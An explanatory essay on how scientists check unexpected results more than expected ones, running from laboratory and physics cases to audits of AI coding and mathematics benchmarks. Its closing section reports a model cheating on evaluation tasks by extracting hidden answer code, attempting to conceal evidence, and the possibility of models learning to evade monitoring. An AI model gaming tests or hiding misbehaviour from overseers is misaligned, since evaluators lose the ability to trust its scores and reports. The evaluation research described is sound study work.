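According to Chinn and Brewer, Pickering and Monts watched chemistry undergraduates obtain correct results that contradicted what they believed. Of these students, 45% said that their data were wrong. About half of that group named a specific fault, and the others gave a vague explanation or simply said there must have been a mistake. The 45% can't be compared directly with the 88%, which is a share of results, not people. But Pickering and Monts knew the right answer, so they could tell that the students were wrong to blame their data, while nobody could tell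 whether the scientists in the 2004 count were mistaken.

### Fixing a result without finding the fault

When an apparatus doesn't work as expected, people often start adjusting it before they have any explanation. In *Pathways to proposing causes for unexpected experimental results*, Ríos, Pollard and colleagues interviewed ten physics students at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2017 while they worked on an amplifier. The circuit had no faults, and by a simple formula its output should have been ten times its input. But the researchers had set the input too large and too fast for the chip, which distorted the output. The students had about 45 minutes to fix the problem while thinking aloud.

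One student, whom the researchers call Plath, saw that the output was much less than ten times the input. She couldn't say why, but she lowered the frequency from a million cycles a second to a thousand, and the output rose to about the right level. It stayed there when she tried a hundred. She suggested only after these tests that the circuit was acting like a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. That described the pattern fairly well, but the underlying cause was a limit on how quickly the chip's output could change.

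Another student, Lorca, was bothered by noise in his signal. He too lowered the frequency, and the signal looked cleaner. He decided that the cables had been causing the noise at high frequencies. Ríos and colleagues point out that the cables had a negligible effect in this circuit, so Lorca had removed the noise but misidentified its source.

Scientists who follow up an unexpected result could make the same mistake. Suppose the immunologist blames the incubator, repeats the experiment at a lower temperature with a fresh tube of antibody, and gets the result she predicted. She may keep believing that the incubator caused the unexpected result when the cause was the old antibody.

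The paper describes only these two students in detail and doesn't report how many of the ten worked this way. The task also encouraged this approach. The researchers had asked the students to make the circuit work, so the students had little reason to think they had discovered anything.

Professional biologists may work in the same way. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared molecular biologists with particle physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In her account, when a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it until something worked, without finding out what had gone wrong, while the physicists put great effort into understanding their detector and its errors.

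This is hard to reconcile with Baker and Dunbar's claim that biologists assume a specific fault and design experiments to reveal it. But both patterns appear in the meeting about Ellen's experiment, where Monica favored whichever method worked and the head insisted on controls. Meetings may also make biologists look more analytical than they are at the bench, because presenters have to give their colleagues reasons.

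### When nobody knows the right result

Plath and Lorca could recognize a working circuit because they knew what its output should be, but scientists studying something new often don't know what result to expect. Michael Lynch, a sociologist who observed a neuroscience laboratory for *Art and Artifact in Laboratory Science* (1985), distinguished between faults that researchers could see in an image, such as damaged tissue, and faults they inferred because an expected effect was missing. A researcher can spot torn tissue without knowing how the experiment should have come out. But when she says that a stain must have failed because the cells look blank, she is relying on her belief that they shouldn't be blank.

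The sociologist Harry Collins argued that this reasoning can become circular. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide which detectors worked, they needed to know which ones gave the right result. That depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and finding that out required a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He concluded that experiments alone could not end the dispute, and that it ended partly because of how physicists judged one another and their work.

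Some doubts about Weber concerned his analysis more than his apparatus. Collins quotes one critic who thought that someone who knew what answer he wanted could rework the data until a bump looked significant. The critic said Weber could have got such a bump "out of pure noise". Chinn and Brewer use him as an example of rejecting data as chance.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, replied that physicists could test a detector without first deciding whether the waves existed. They put pulses of known energy into the bars and checked whether the detectors registered them. Weber argued that his method of analysis was better suited to real waves, so his critics applied it to their own data and still found no sign of waves. They also found mistakes in his work, including an error in a computer program.

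The pulses were a known-standard control, like the cells on which the immunologist tries her antibody. Collins objected that they were a fair test only if a gravitational wave would affect the bar in the same way. That is true, but every control depends on some such assumption, and physicists could examine this one separately from Weber's claim. Franklin's reply therefore seems stronger than Collins's argument where such a control exists. The reasoning Collins described is completely circular only when scientists have no test of the method except the disputed result.

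### Why the first response may differ between fields

Plath could test a change in seconds by turning a dial, while Ellen had to wait about six weeks for each result. Trickett's team thought repeating the work would have been costly for both the astronomers and the physicist. The astronomers discussed whether more observations of the puzzling patch of gas would be worth the expense, and one planned to model it on a computer instead. The physicist decided to ask the colleague who had run the experiments. When work is slow or expensive to repeat, scientists may be just as quick to blame the method but test fewer of their suspicions.

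They can partly make up for this by comparing features within the data they already have. When the astronomers saw the velocity lines dip, they looked at the rest of the galaxy, and one of them remarked that it happened "only in this region". A fault in the telescope would probably have distorted other parts of the image too, so the surrounding gas served as a rough control. The scientists made such comparisons significantly more often for anomalies than for expected features. This check would miss interference confined to one part of the image.

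The strength of a theory also affects how readily people doubt the data. In the experiment reported in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992), Chinn and Brewer gave some people a lot of evidence that a meteor impact had killed the dinosaurs. These people were less likely to abandon the theory after reading evidence against it than people who had received less support for it. The physicist with the laser model seems to have behaved similarly. He generally trusted his model's output, but when a peak he was sure of didn't appear, he enlarged the plot until he could see it.

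Baker found little sign that working scientists were more attached to their theories than people in a two-hour experiment, though she had thought they might be. Most of the scientists' theories were too unfinished for anyone to be committed to them. The scientist most reluctant to give up a theory had one that was fully worked out.

This suggests that Baker's immunologists theorized so freely, while the scientists in the 2004 study blamed their methods, partly because the immunologists' theories could still be adjusted to fit a surprising result. If the new techniques in the 2004 laboratories also contributed to the difference, scientists within a single laboratory should blame their methods less often as a technique becomes reliable. Dunbar recorded the same projects for a year, so his recordings might show whether this happened.

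## When the search for errors depends on which way a result points

Scientists often have good reason to check a surprising result, but if they check only the surprises, they miss faulty experiments that gave the results they predicted. The scientists studied in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* gave little scrutiny to results that matched their predictions. Even if they were right every time they blamed the method for a surprise, the errors they left uncorrected would mostly have favored their predictions.

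A directional error search is a search for errors whose start, effort or stopping point depends on which way the result points. It has three forms, and the immunologist who predicts that her antibody will stop cells from sticking to an organ could fall into any of them:

- She checks only some results. If the cells stick, she tests the antibody. If they don't, she writes up the result, although dying cells might also have failed to stick.
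- She stops checking once the result looks right. She tries a new tube of antibody, then a different incubator, then fresh cells. She repeats the experiment after each change and stops the first time the cells don't stick.
- She gives the same flaw more weight in one direction. The incubator was a degree too warm in two of her runs, and she discards the run in which the cells stuck but keeps the other.

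A scientist needn't be dishonest for her search for errors to depend on which way a result points. Each decision can look sensible by itself, since a warm incubator, for example, can ruin a run.

How hard a scientist looks for errors in a result can depend on what she expects or on what she wants. The two usually coincide, because people tend to test ideas they hope are right, but someone testing a long-shot cancer drug may want it to work and expect it to fail. If a tumor shrinks, she has reason to check the result because she didn't expect it, but she is tempted not to because she wanted it. The argument for doubting surprising results first applies only to expectations, because wanting a cure is no reason to trust the result. The meeting records can't separate the two, because Fugelsang and colleagues compared each result only with the scientists' prediction. They thought motives surely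 played a part, and left the question to future research. To answer it, someone would have to ask scientists before each experiment what they expected and what they hoped for, and then study the cases where the answers differed.

### What one-sided checking does to the record

Suppose a laboratory tests 200 predictions, 100 of which are false, with one run for each. As in the earlier example, 30% of runs are faulty, and a faulty run has an even chance of giving the right reading. About 15% of all runs therefore give a wrong reading.

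If nobody checks anything, the results contradict 85 of the false predictions and wrongly agree with the other 15. They agree with 85 of the true predictions and wrongly contradict 15. The record then has 100 contradictions, which equals the number of false predictions, but 30 of the readings are wrong, 15 in each direction.

Now suppose the scientists check every contradiction and repair every fault they find, but never check an agreement. The 15 wrong contradictions become agreements, so the record contains 85 contradictions and 115 agreements, 15 of them wrong. Checking has halved the number of errors, but all the remaining ones favor the predictions. Anyone who used the record to judge the laboratory's theories would think that 115 of the 200 predictions were true.

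The scientists could have avoided this without extra work. If they had checked 100 results chosen at random, they would also have removed about 15 errors, and the remaining errors would have pointed in each direction about equally often.

When most predictions are true, checking only the results that contradict them finds more errors than checking at random. Suppose 160 of the 200 predictions are true. The unchecked record then has 58 contradictions, which include 24 of the 30 wrong readings. Checking those 58 results removes 24 errors, while checking 58 results at random removes only about nine. The six errors that remain all favor the predictions, and they make 15% of the 40 false predictions look true, the same share as before. Checking surprising results, however carefully, does not stop a false prediction from passing on its first run.

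Stopping once the result looks right can do more damage. Suppose the scientists respond to a contradiction by simply running the experiment again, up to three runs in all, and record an agreement as soon as they get one. A false prediction has a 15% chance of passing on a single run. The chance that it fails three independent runs is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so it passes 39% of the time. With 100 false predictions, the record ends up with about 39 wrong readings, which is more than if nobody had repeated anything. (If the same fault persists through every run, the figure stays at 15%.)

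Giving a flaw more weight when a result points one way can mislead even when the flaw is real. Suppose the scientists can recognize every faulty run but discard only those that contradict the prediction. They throw out 30 runs, all of them faulty. The record still shows 100 agreements and 70 contradictions, and all 15 wrong readings left in it agree with the predictions. A colleague who reviewed the discarded runs would find a good reason for each one. She would see the problem only by looking at the runs they kept.

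| What the scientists do (100 true and 100 false predictions) | Agreements | Contradictions | Wrong readings for the prediction | Wrong readings against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checks | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Check and repair every contradiction | 115 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Repeat up to three times until the result agrees | 138 | 62 | 39 | 0 |
| Discard faulty runs only if they contradict | 100 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
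| Run everything three times and take the majority | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 |

Some scientists have recommended being stricter with results that fit their expectations. Fugelsang and colleagues begin their paper with the biologist Thomas Huxley's remark, made in 1860, that science warned him to demand stronger evidence for a view that suited his preconceptions than for one he had been hostile to. This search for errors also depends on which way a result points, and someone who followed Huxley's rule would be left with errors that all went against her predictions. The rule makes more sense as a correction for people who know that they tend to do the opposite.

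### Errors that favor the hypothesis

To find out whether errors tend to favor the hypothesis, researchers need an independent record of what happened. In 1978, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies in which a human observer and a mechanical device had recorded the same responses. The studies covered more than 300 observers and roughly 140,000 observations. According to Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, about two-thirds of the recording errors favored the observer's hypothesis, significantly more than half.

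Rosenthal's figure could have arisen in two ways. Observers may have made more errors in the direction they expected, or they may have made errors equally often in both directions and corrected more of those that went against their expectations. Only the second involves a directional search for errors. For example, if 100 errors split evenly and the observers caught half of the 50 unfavorable ones, 75 would remain, and 50 of those, or two-thirds, would favor the hypothesis.

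Published statistics allow a similar check, because readers can recalculate some of them. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below .05. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a reported p-value that doesn't match them reveals a mistake.

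Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, checked 281 articles this way and found that around 18% of the statistical results contained an error. In around 15% of the articles, recalculation turned at least one significant result into a nonsignificant one or the reverse. They describe these errors as "often in line with researchers' expectations". They also asked authors whose articles contained errors for the raw data, promising anonymity, but only 24% shared it, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *more bad news the misreporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011). They therefore couldn't trace how the mistake had happened in most of those articles.

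In a larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) did the recalculation with a computer program, statcheck. It extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles in eight journals. Half of the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed the conclusion. These more serious errors were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as nonsignificant.

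Psychologists usually hope for significant results, so this is the pattern one would expect if they rechecked their calculations mainly when they were disappointed. But there are other possible reasons for it:

- Journals may prefer significant results. A mistake that creates one helps an article into print, while a mistake that hides one may keep the article out.
- Some researchers knowingly round a p-value down to get below .05. Psychologists have admitted to this in a survey, though less often than to most other questionable practices.
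- The program makes mistakes of its own. If an author used a one-sided test without saying so, statcheck can wrongly flag a significant result.

The program also errs in the opposite direction by flagging some results that authors had adjusted for running many tests. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles, it found serious errors at about the same rate (1.0% against 0.9%), so its mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference. The published errors lean toward the results that researchers usually want, but nobody observed whether the psychologists checked their work, so we can't tell from the errors how this happened.

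### Measurements that agree too well

Physicists keep measuring the same quantities more precisely, so we can see how wrong the earlier measurements were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) did this in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. The blog Overcoming Bias gives some of their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a range where only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% fell outside it, with a median of 14%.

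This shows overconfidence, but not that the search for errors depended on which way a result pointed, because a physicist who overlooked faults equally often in both directions would be overconfident too. Jeng describes two other results from the same study that are more relevant. Measurements of the speed of light clustered around one value for many years, then jumped to another, often several error bars away. Independent measurements with no shared faults should have scattered around the true value. Physicists may have stopped looking for errors once their results matched the accepted figure, although a faulty correction that they all used would also produce a cluster.

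The other result concerns the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The US National Bureau of Standards maintained its own version of the ohm, and the ratio between the true ohm and this version should have been one if all the calibrations were right. Measurements of the ratio were too close to one. Given their error bars, such close agreement had only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring. Physicists had no theory that predicted the values of the other constants in the comparison, and measurements of those constants were too spread out. The contrast suggests that knowing the answer drew the measurements toward it. But the physicists may have been more cautious about their error bars for this ratio, and because the comparison covered several quantities, one odd case is less surprising than the 1 in 200 figure suggests.

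A much larger comparison, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2016), supports the same conclusion. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and measured how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about six times in ten million.

| Type of measurement | Pairs that disagreed this much |
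|---|---|
| Medical research | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| National laboratories comparing measurement standards | 6.2% |
| All comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In the other fields, scientists often knew what earlier studies had found, and their results disagreed much less. This could be because they searched harder for errors when they got an unusual value. However, the comparisons between laboratories included commercial laboratories and tasks as different as dating archaeological samples and testing food, so the measurements may also have been harder or the estimates of uncertainty poorer. The national laboratories are a fairer comparison, since their work should be among the most accurate there is,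 and even their results disagreed more often than those of the particle physicists.

Bailey also points out that comparing a result with earlier data or with theory is a legitimate way to find unknown faults. The problem arises when researchers stop looking for faults because the results agree. At CERN's Large Electron Positron collider, nobody realized for five years that nearby trains were affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Then physicists improved their monitoring of the accelerator's magnetic field, noticed odd variations and eventually traced them to current leaking from the railway. They could have found the fault this way whatever mass they had measured.

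Historical cases give a better idea of how agreement might end a search for errors. In 1915 Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas measured g, a number that relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, give or take 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work, reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, and said that 1.0 was within his margin of error. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised g and left alone those that lowered it. Barnett's change of mind is stronger evidence, because his earlier values are on record and were closer to the correct one.

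An early measurement of the pressure of light may be another example. The physicists Nichols and Hull reported that their result agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Others later found several mistakes in their calculations, such as logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected result was 10% off. Jeng thinks that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement look worse, which is plausible but impossible to test.

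Gregor Mendel's pea experiments show how hard it is to identify the form of bias from the results alone. The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that only about 3 in 100,000 repetitions of the experiments would match the theory as closely as Mendel's counts did. One historian suggested that Mendel had kept a running total and stopped counting when the ratio looked right. Another suggested that he had unconsciously sorted ambiguous peas in favor of his theory, which would also have improved the match.

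### Feynman's story about the electron

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known description of a directional error search. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops fall, and his answer was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists each got a number a little higher than the last, until they reached the right one. They looked for a reason a number might be wrong when it was far above Millikan's, but "they didn't look so hard" when it was close to his.

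Feynman cited no source. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a page on a programming website, lists 17 published values from 1913 to 1951, including several reviews of earlier work. Some of the measurements are below, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs:

| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
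| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| Modern value | | | 1.6022 |

These figures fit the story only in part. Wadlund's value is suspiciously close to Millikan's. But Bäcklin's, a year later, is about two-thirds of the way from Millikan's to the modern value, and Bearden's is already slightly too high. Two oil-drop values from 1936 lie on opposite sides of the modern one, and the lower is below Millikan's. The values changed mostly over about three years, as physicists began to use X-rays, rather than in a long, slow climb.

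The list doesn't prove Feynman wrong about how people checked their work, though. It contains no new measurements between 1917 and 1928 and includes only published values. If someone got a high number and corrected it downward before publishing, the list would show only the corrected number. To test Feynman's explanation, a historian would need the notebooks of the physicists who followed Millikan. Until then, his story is a good illustration of how the search for errors can depend on which way a result points, but weak evidence that this happened.

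Millikan wrote in 1913 that he had included every drop he experimented on during 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks, which historians have studied, show that he left some out, in many cases after calculating their charge. Jeng accepts that the equipment clearly malfunctioned for some drops and that others failed consistency checks. But he says Millikan rejected a few drops only because their charge was too far from what Millikan believed to be correct, and thinks this appears to cross the line into fraud.

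SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* is more sympathetic, suggesting that Millikan was still getting the apparatus to work during the early runs and that his exclusions reflect an experimenter's judgment of which observations to trust. On April 10, 1912, he wrote "Beauty Publish" next to one drop, then crossed it out and wrote "Brownian came in", meaning that collisions with air molecules had disturbed the drop's motion. That may have been a good reason to reject it. Someone would have to look for equally disturbed drops among those he published to find out whether he applied that reason only to unwelcome results.

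### Fast neutrinos and gravitational waves

Two later claims in physics, both of which turned out to be wrong, seem to offer a natural comparison because one contradicted an accepted theory and the other supported a popular one. In September 2011 the OPERA team announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had traveled from CERN and reached a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. In March 2014 the BICEP2 team, using a telescope at the South Pole, announced a pattern in the oldest light in the universe. They attributed it to gravitational waves from a burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, as the theory of inflation predicts.

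| | OPERA | BICEP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the announcement | Months of checks on timing and distance, with help from outside measurement institutes | Years of analysis, including comparisons between parts of the data to expose instrument faults. The team relied on models to estimate the effect of dust in our galaxy |
| Checks afterwards | A new run with shorter pulses gave the same result. The team then found a loose fiber-optic connection and a faulty clock. In 2012 OPERA and other detectors measured a normal speed | The Planck satellite found much more dust than the models had suggested. A joint analysis by the two teams in 2015 found no significant sign of gravitational waves |

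The way the teams presented their results fits the idea that people doubt unwelcome results more. OPERA's physicists said they couldn't explain their result and asked others to examine it. The BICEP2 team announced a discovery before Planck's measurements of dust in that part of the sky were public. But that team also had a reason to hurry, because rivals were looking for the same signal. And its result was partly a surprise, since the signal was stronger than many physicists had expected.

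The BICEP2 team looked hard for faults in its telescope. The telescope had worked, but the team explained a real signal incorrectly. OPERA's physicists missed a loose cable despite months of suspicion about their result. Comparing the two cases therefore shows little about how much each team checked, and nothing about what either would have done if its result had come out the other way.

OPERA's two faults show how an expected result could have gone unchecked. The loose cable made the neutrinos seem to arrive too early, and the clock made them seem to arrive too late. The cable had the larger effect, so the result looked impossible and physicists kept searching. If the two effects had canceled out, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at about the speed of light, and probably nobody would have looked for a loose cable.

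### Testing whether seeing the result matters

Scientists can test whether knowing a result affects their analysis by hiding it from themselves until they have finished, a method called blind analysis. A group led by the physicist William Fairbank used it after reporting signs of free quarks, particles with a third of an electron's charge. The group had measured charges of about −0.34, 0 and +0.33 on small metal spheres, as the quark theory suggested, but other laboratories found no free quarks. Some physicists suspected that the group's expectations had influenced the complicated calculations that turned the raw data into charges.

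The group therefore added a random number to the data, redid the calculations without knowing what the number was, and subtracted it only at the end. According to Jeng, the charges came out as about +0.19 and +0.25, which fitted neither the quark theory nor any other major theory. This suggests that seeing the results had influenced the first analysis. The evidence would be stronger if the group had also repeated the analysis without hiding anything, because complicated calculations might give a different answer the second time anyway.

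If a blind analysis gives the same answer, seeing the result probably didn't matter, but the answer may still be wrong. OPERA's physicists had also hidden their result until the end of the analysis, by using timing values they knew were out of date. This kept them from steering toward the answer they expected, but it couldn't reveal a loose cable.

### Signs in a laboratory's records

An observer could start by counting how often scientists check results that match their predictions and how often they check results that don't. Surprises may deserve more checks, so the observer would learn more from how often each kind of check finds a fault. If the few checks on matching results find faults nearly as often as the checks on surprises, the laboratory is probably missing many faults in results it likes. But scientists may have had special reasons to doubt the matching results they chose to check.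 Checking a random sample of matching results would avoid this problem, and auditors of AI benchmarks could do the same. For the 2004 study, the sample would come from the 194 results that matched the predictions.

The order of the runs can show whether scientists stop once they get the answer they expect. If they nearly always repeat an experiment after a result that contradicts their prediction and stop at the first one that agrees, they are following the rule that let 39% of false predictions pass. If they had set the number of runs beforehand, they would sometimes keep going after a result that agreed. Feynman used to ask experimenters at Caltech how they had decided when to stop correcting a result, and whether they had decided before they could see how the corrections would change it. Dated notes would help an observer work out when scientists decided to stop.

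The reasons for discarding runs need a different check. If a scientist discarded a run because the incubator was a degree too warm, the observer should look for equally warm runs among those she kept. If there are many, and nearly all of them agree with her predictions, that would suggest she cared about the temperature mainly when she didn't like the result. If there are only a few, she may have simply overlooked the temperature in those runs.

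Recordings of laboratory meetings are a poor source for all of these checks because they can miss failed runs. Notebooks and instrument logs are more likely to include them, but often don't record why someone started or stopped a check. An observer would need the logs to find every run, and interviews like Dunbar's, held soon after each decision, to find out why the scientist made it.

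## Which surprising results get checked in AI evaluations

Researchers who evaluate an AI model face the same choice as a scientist with a strange result. They give the model a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and a grader, usually a computer program, passes or fails each attempt. The score may reflect the model's ability, or it may be too low because the grader failed good work, or too high because the model had seen the answers or found a way around the task. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators described several cases in which they looked for such faults.

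### Failures and passes on a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and it succeeds only if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

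According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

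- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests looked for a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's list has no category for tests that pass wrong solutions, and the audit was unlikely to find many. Models tend to pass a lenient test every time, so most problems that have lenient tests would be among the 362 that the engineers didn't review.

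OpenAI did check passes for a different fault, that the model might have remembered a solution instead of working it out. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing these problems was like getting a signal from the uninduced cells in Ellen's experiment, which would have meant that something was wrong.

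OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official fix or details of the description for at least some problems, so they had evidently seen those problems in training. OpenAI had now checked whether failures came from bad tests and whether passes came from memory, but it hadn't checked whether passes came from bad tests.

In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on a review of 265 AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that the maintainers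 would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. They rejected some only for poor style, so this isn't the share of wrong solutions, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code.

METR also ran a small check for the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem (3.7%). OpenAI's figure was much higher, at 59.4%, but OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR counted only actual rejections. With only 27 problems in METR's sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

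OpenAI's audit suggests that scores on SWE-bench Verified are too low, and METR's suggests that they are too high. Both can be right, because some of the benchmark's tests can be too strict and others too lenient. The audits also used different standards, and a fix that works can still be too messy for a maintainer to accept.

At least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, counting only the 82 that OpenAI's audit found. The research institute Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5% to 10% had errors. Its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

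### A second audit that looked for lenient tests

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

This time OpenAI checked both failures and passes for errors. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it wanted to make sure that failures reflected real limits of the models and that passes reflected complete solutions. Reviewers could mark a task if an incomplete fix would pass its tests.

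An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. They disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) according to the agent review and 9.4% (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers.

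The audit may still have missed many lenient tests, because only the flagged tasks got the deeper review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a lenient test produces few failures. The engineers also saw no tasks that the filter had cleared, so the audit doesn't show how often they would call a sound task broken. OpenAI could have addressed both problems by mixing a random sample of the other 445 tasks into the deeper review.

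According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied the official fixes for SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' records of past changes. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for that reason.

Evaluators can also test their own setup before they trust its scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes doing this by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This resembles checking an instrument against a known standard, except that OpenAI's scores are themselves measurements. If the two setups shared a fault, the scores would still match, just as physicists could agree with Millikan on an incorrect value for the electron's charge.

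### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

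Epoch seems to have reviewed the whole benchmark, not just the problems that models failed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings much the same. Even an impartial review of an answer key should raise scores, because correcting a wrong answer gives credit to models that solved the problem. It rarely takes credit away from a model, since the model would have to have given the same wrong answer as the key.

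Epoch AI also checked a surprising success. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a hardest-tier problem that no model had solved before. The model seemed to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions, so Epoch also checked whether GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 problems but the solutions to only 237. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. In the hardest tier, it did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 55% of them and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. An evaluator can make this comparison whether or not a score is surprising.

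An earlier disagreement about FrontierMath shows how hard it can be to explain a surprising score afterwards. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but when Epoch tested the model in April 2025, it solved about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had changed since then. Either change could have contributed to the gap, but the article doesn't establish how much.

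### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

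| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a model this capable. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

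METR published all three figures, so readers could see how much the answer depended on the choice of method. A laboratory that reported only the figure closest to its expectations would have hidden this. METR also thought that the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often models cheat, so the amount of cheating may reflect the evaluation as well as the model.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, because that fitted the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable if those scores are sound, but the model may have cheated on some of those benchmarks too. The trend is also a weak guide to whether a model has broken it, because METR would have had the same reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead even if it really was.

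METR was more suspicious of good news about the model's behavior. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported open misbehavior, including attempts to conceal evidence. METR said it could become more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator who thinks this way needs some other evidence that could be reassuring, because otherwise no result could reassure them. METR said checking whether models were evading the monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

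### Error rates of automated safety audits

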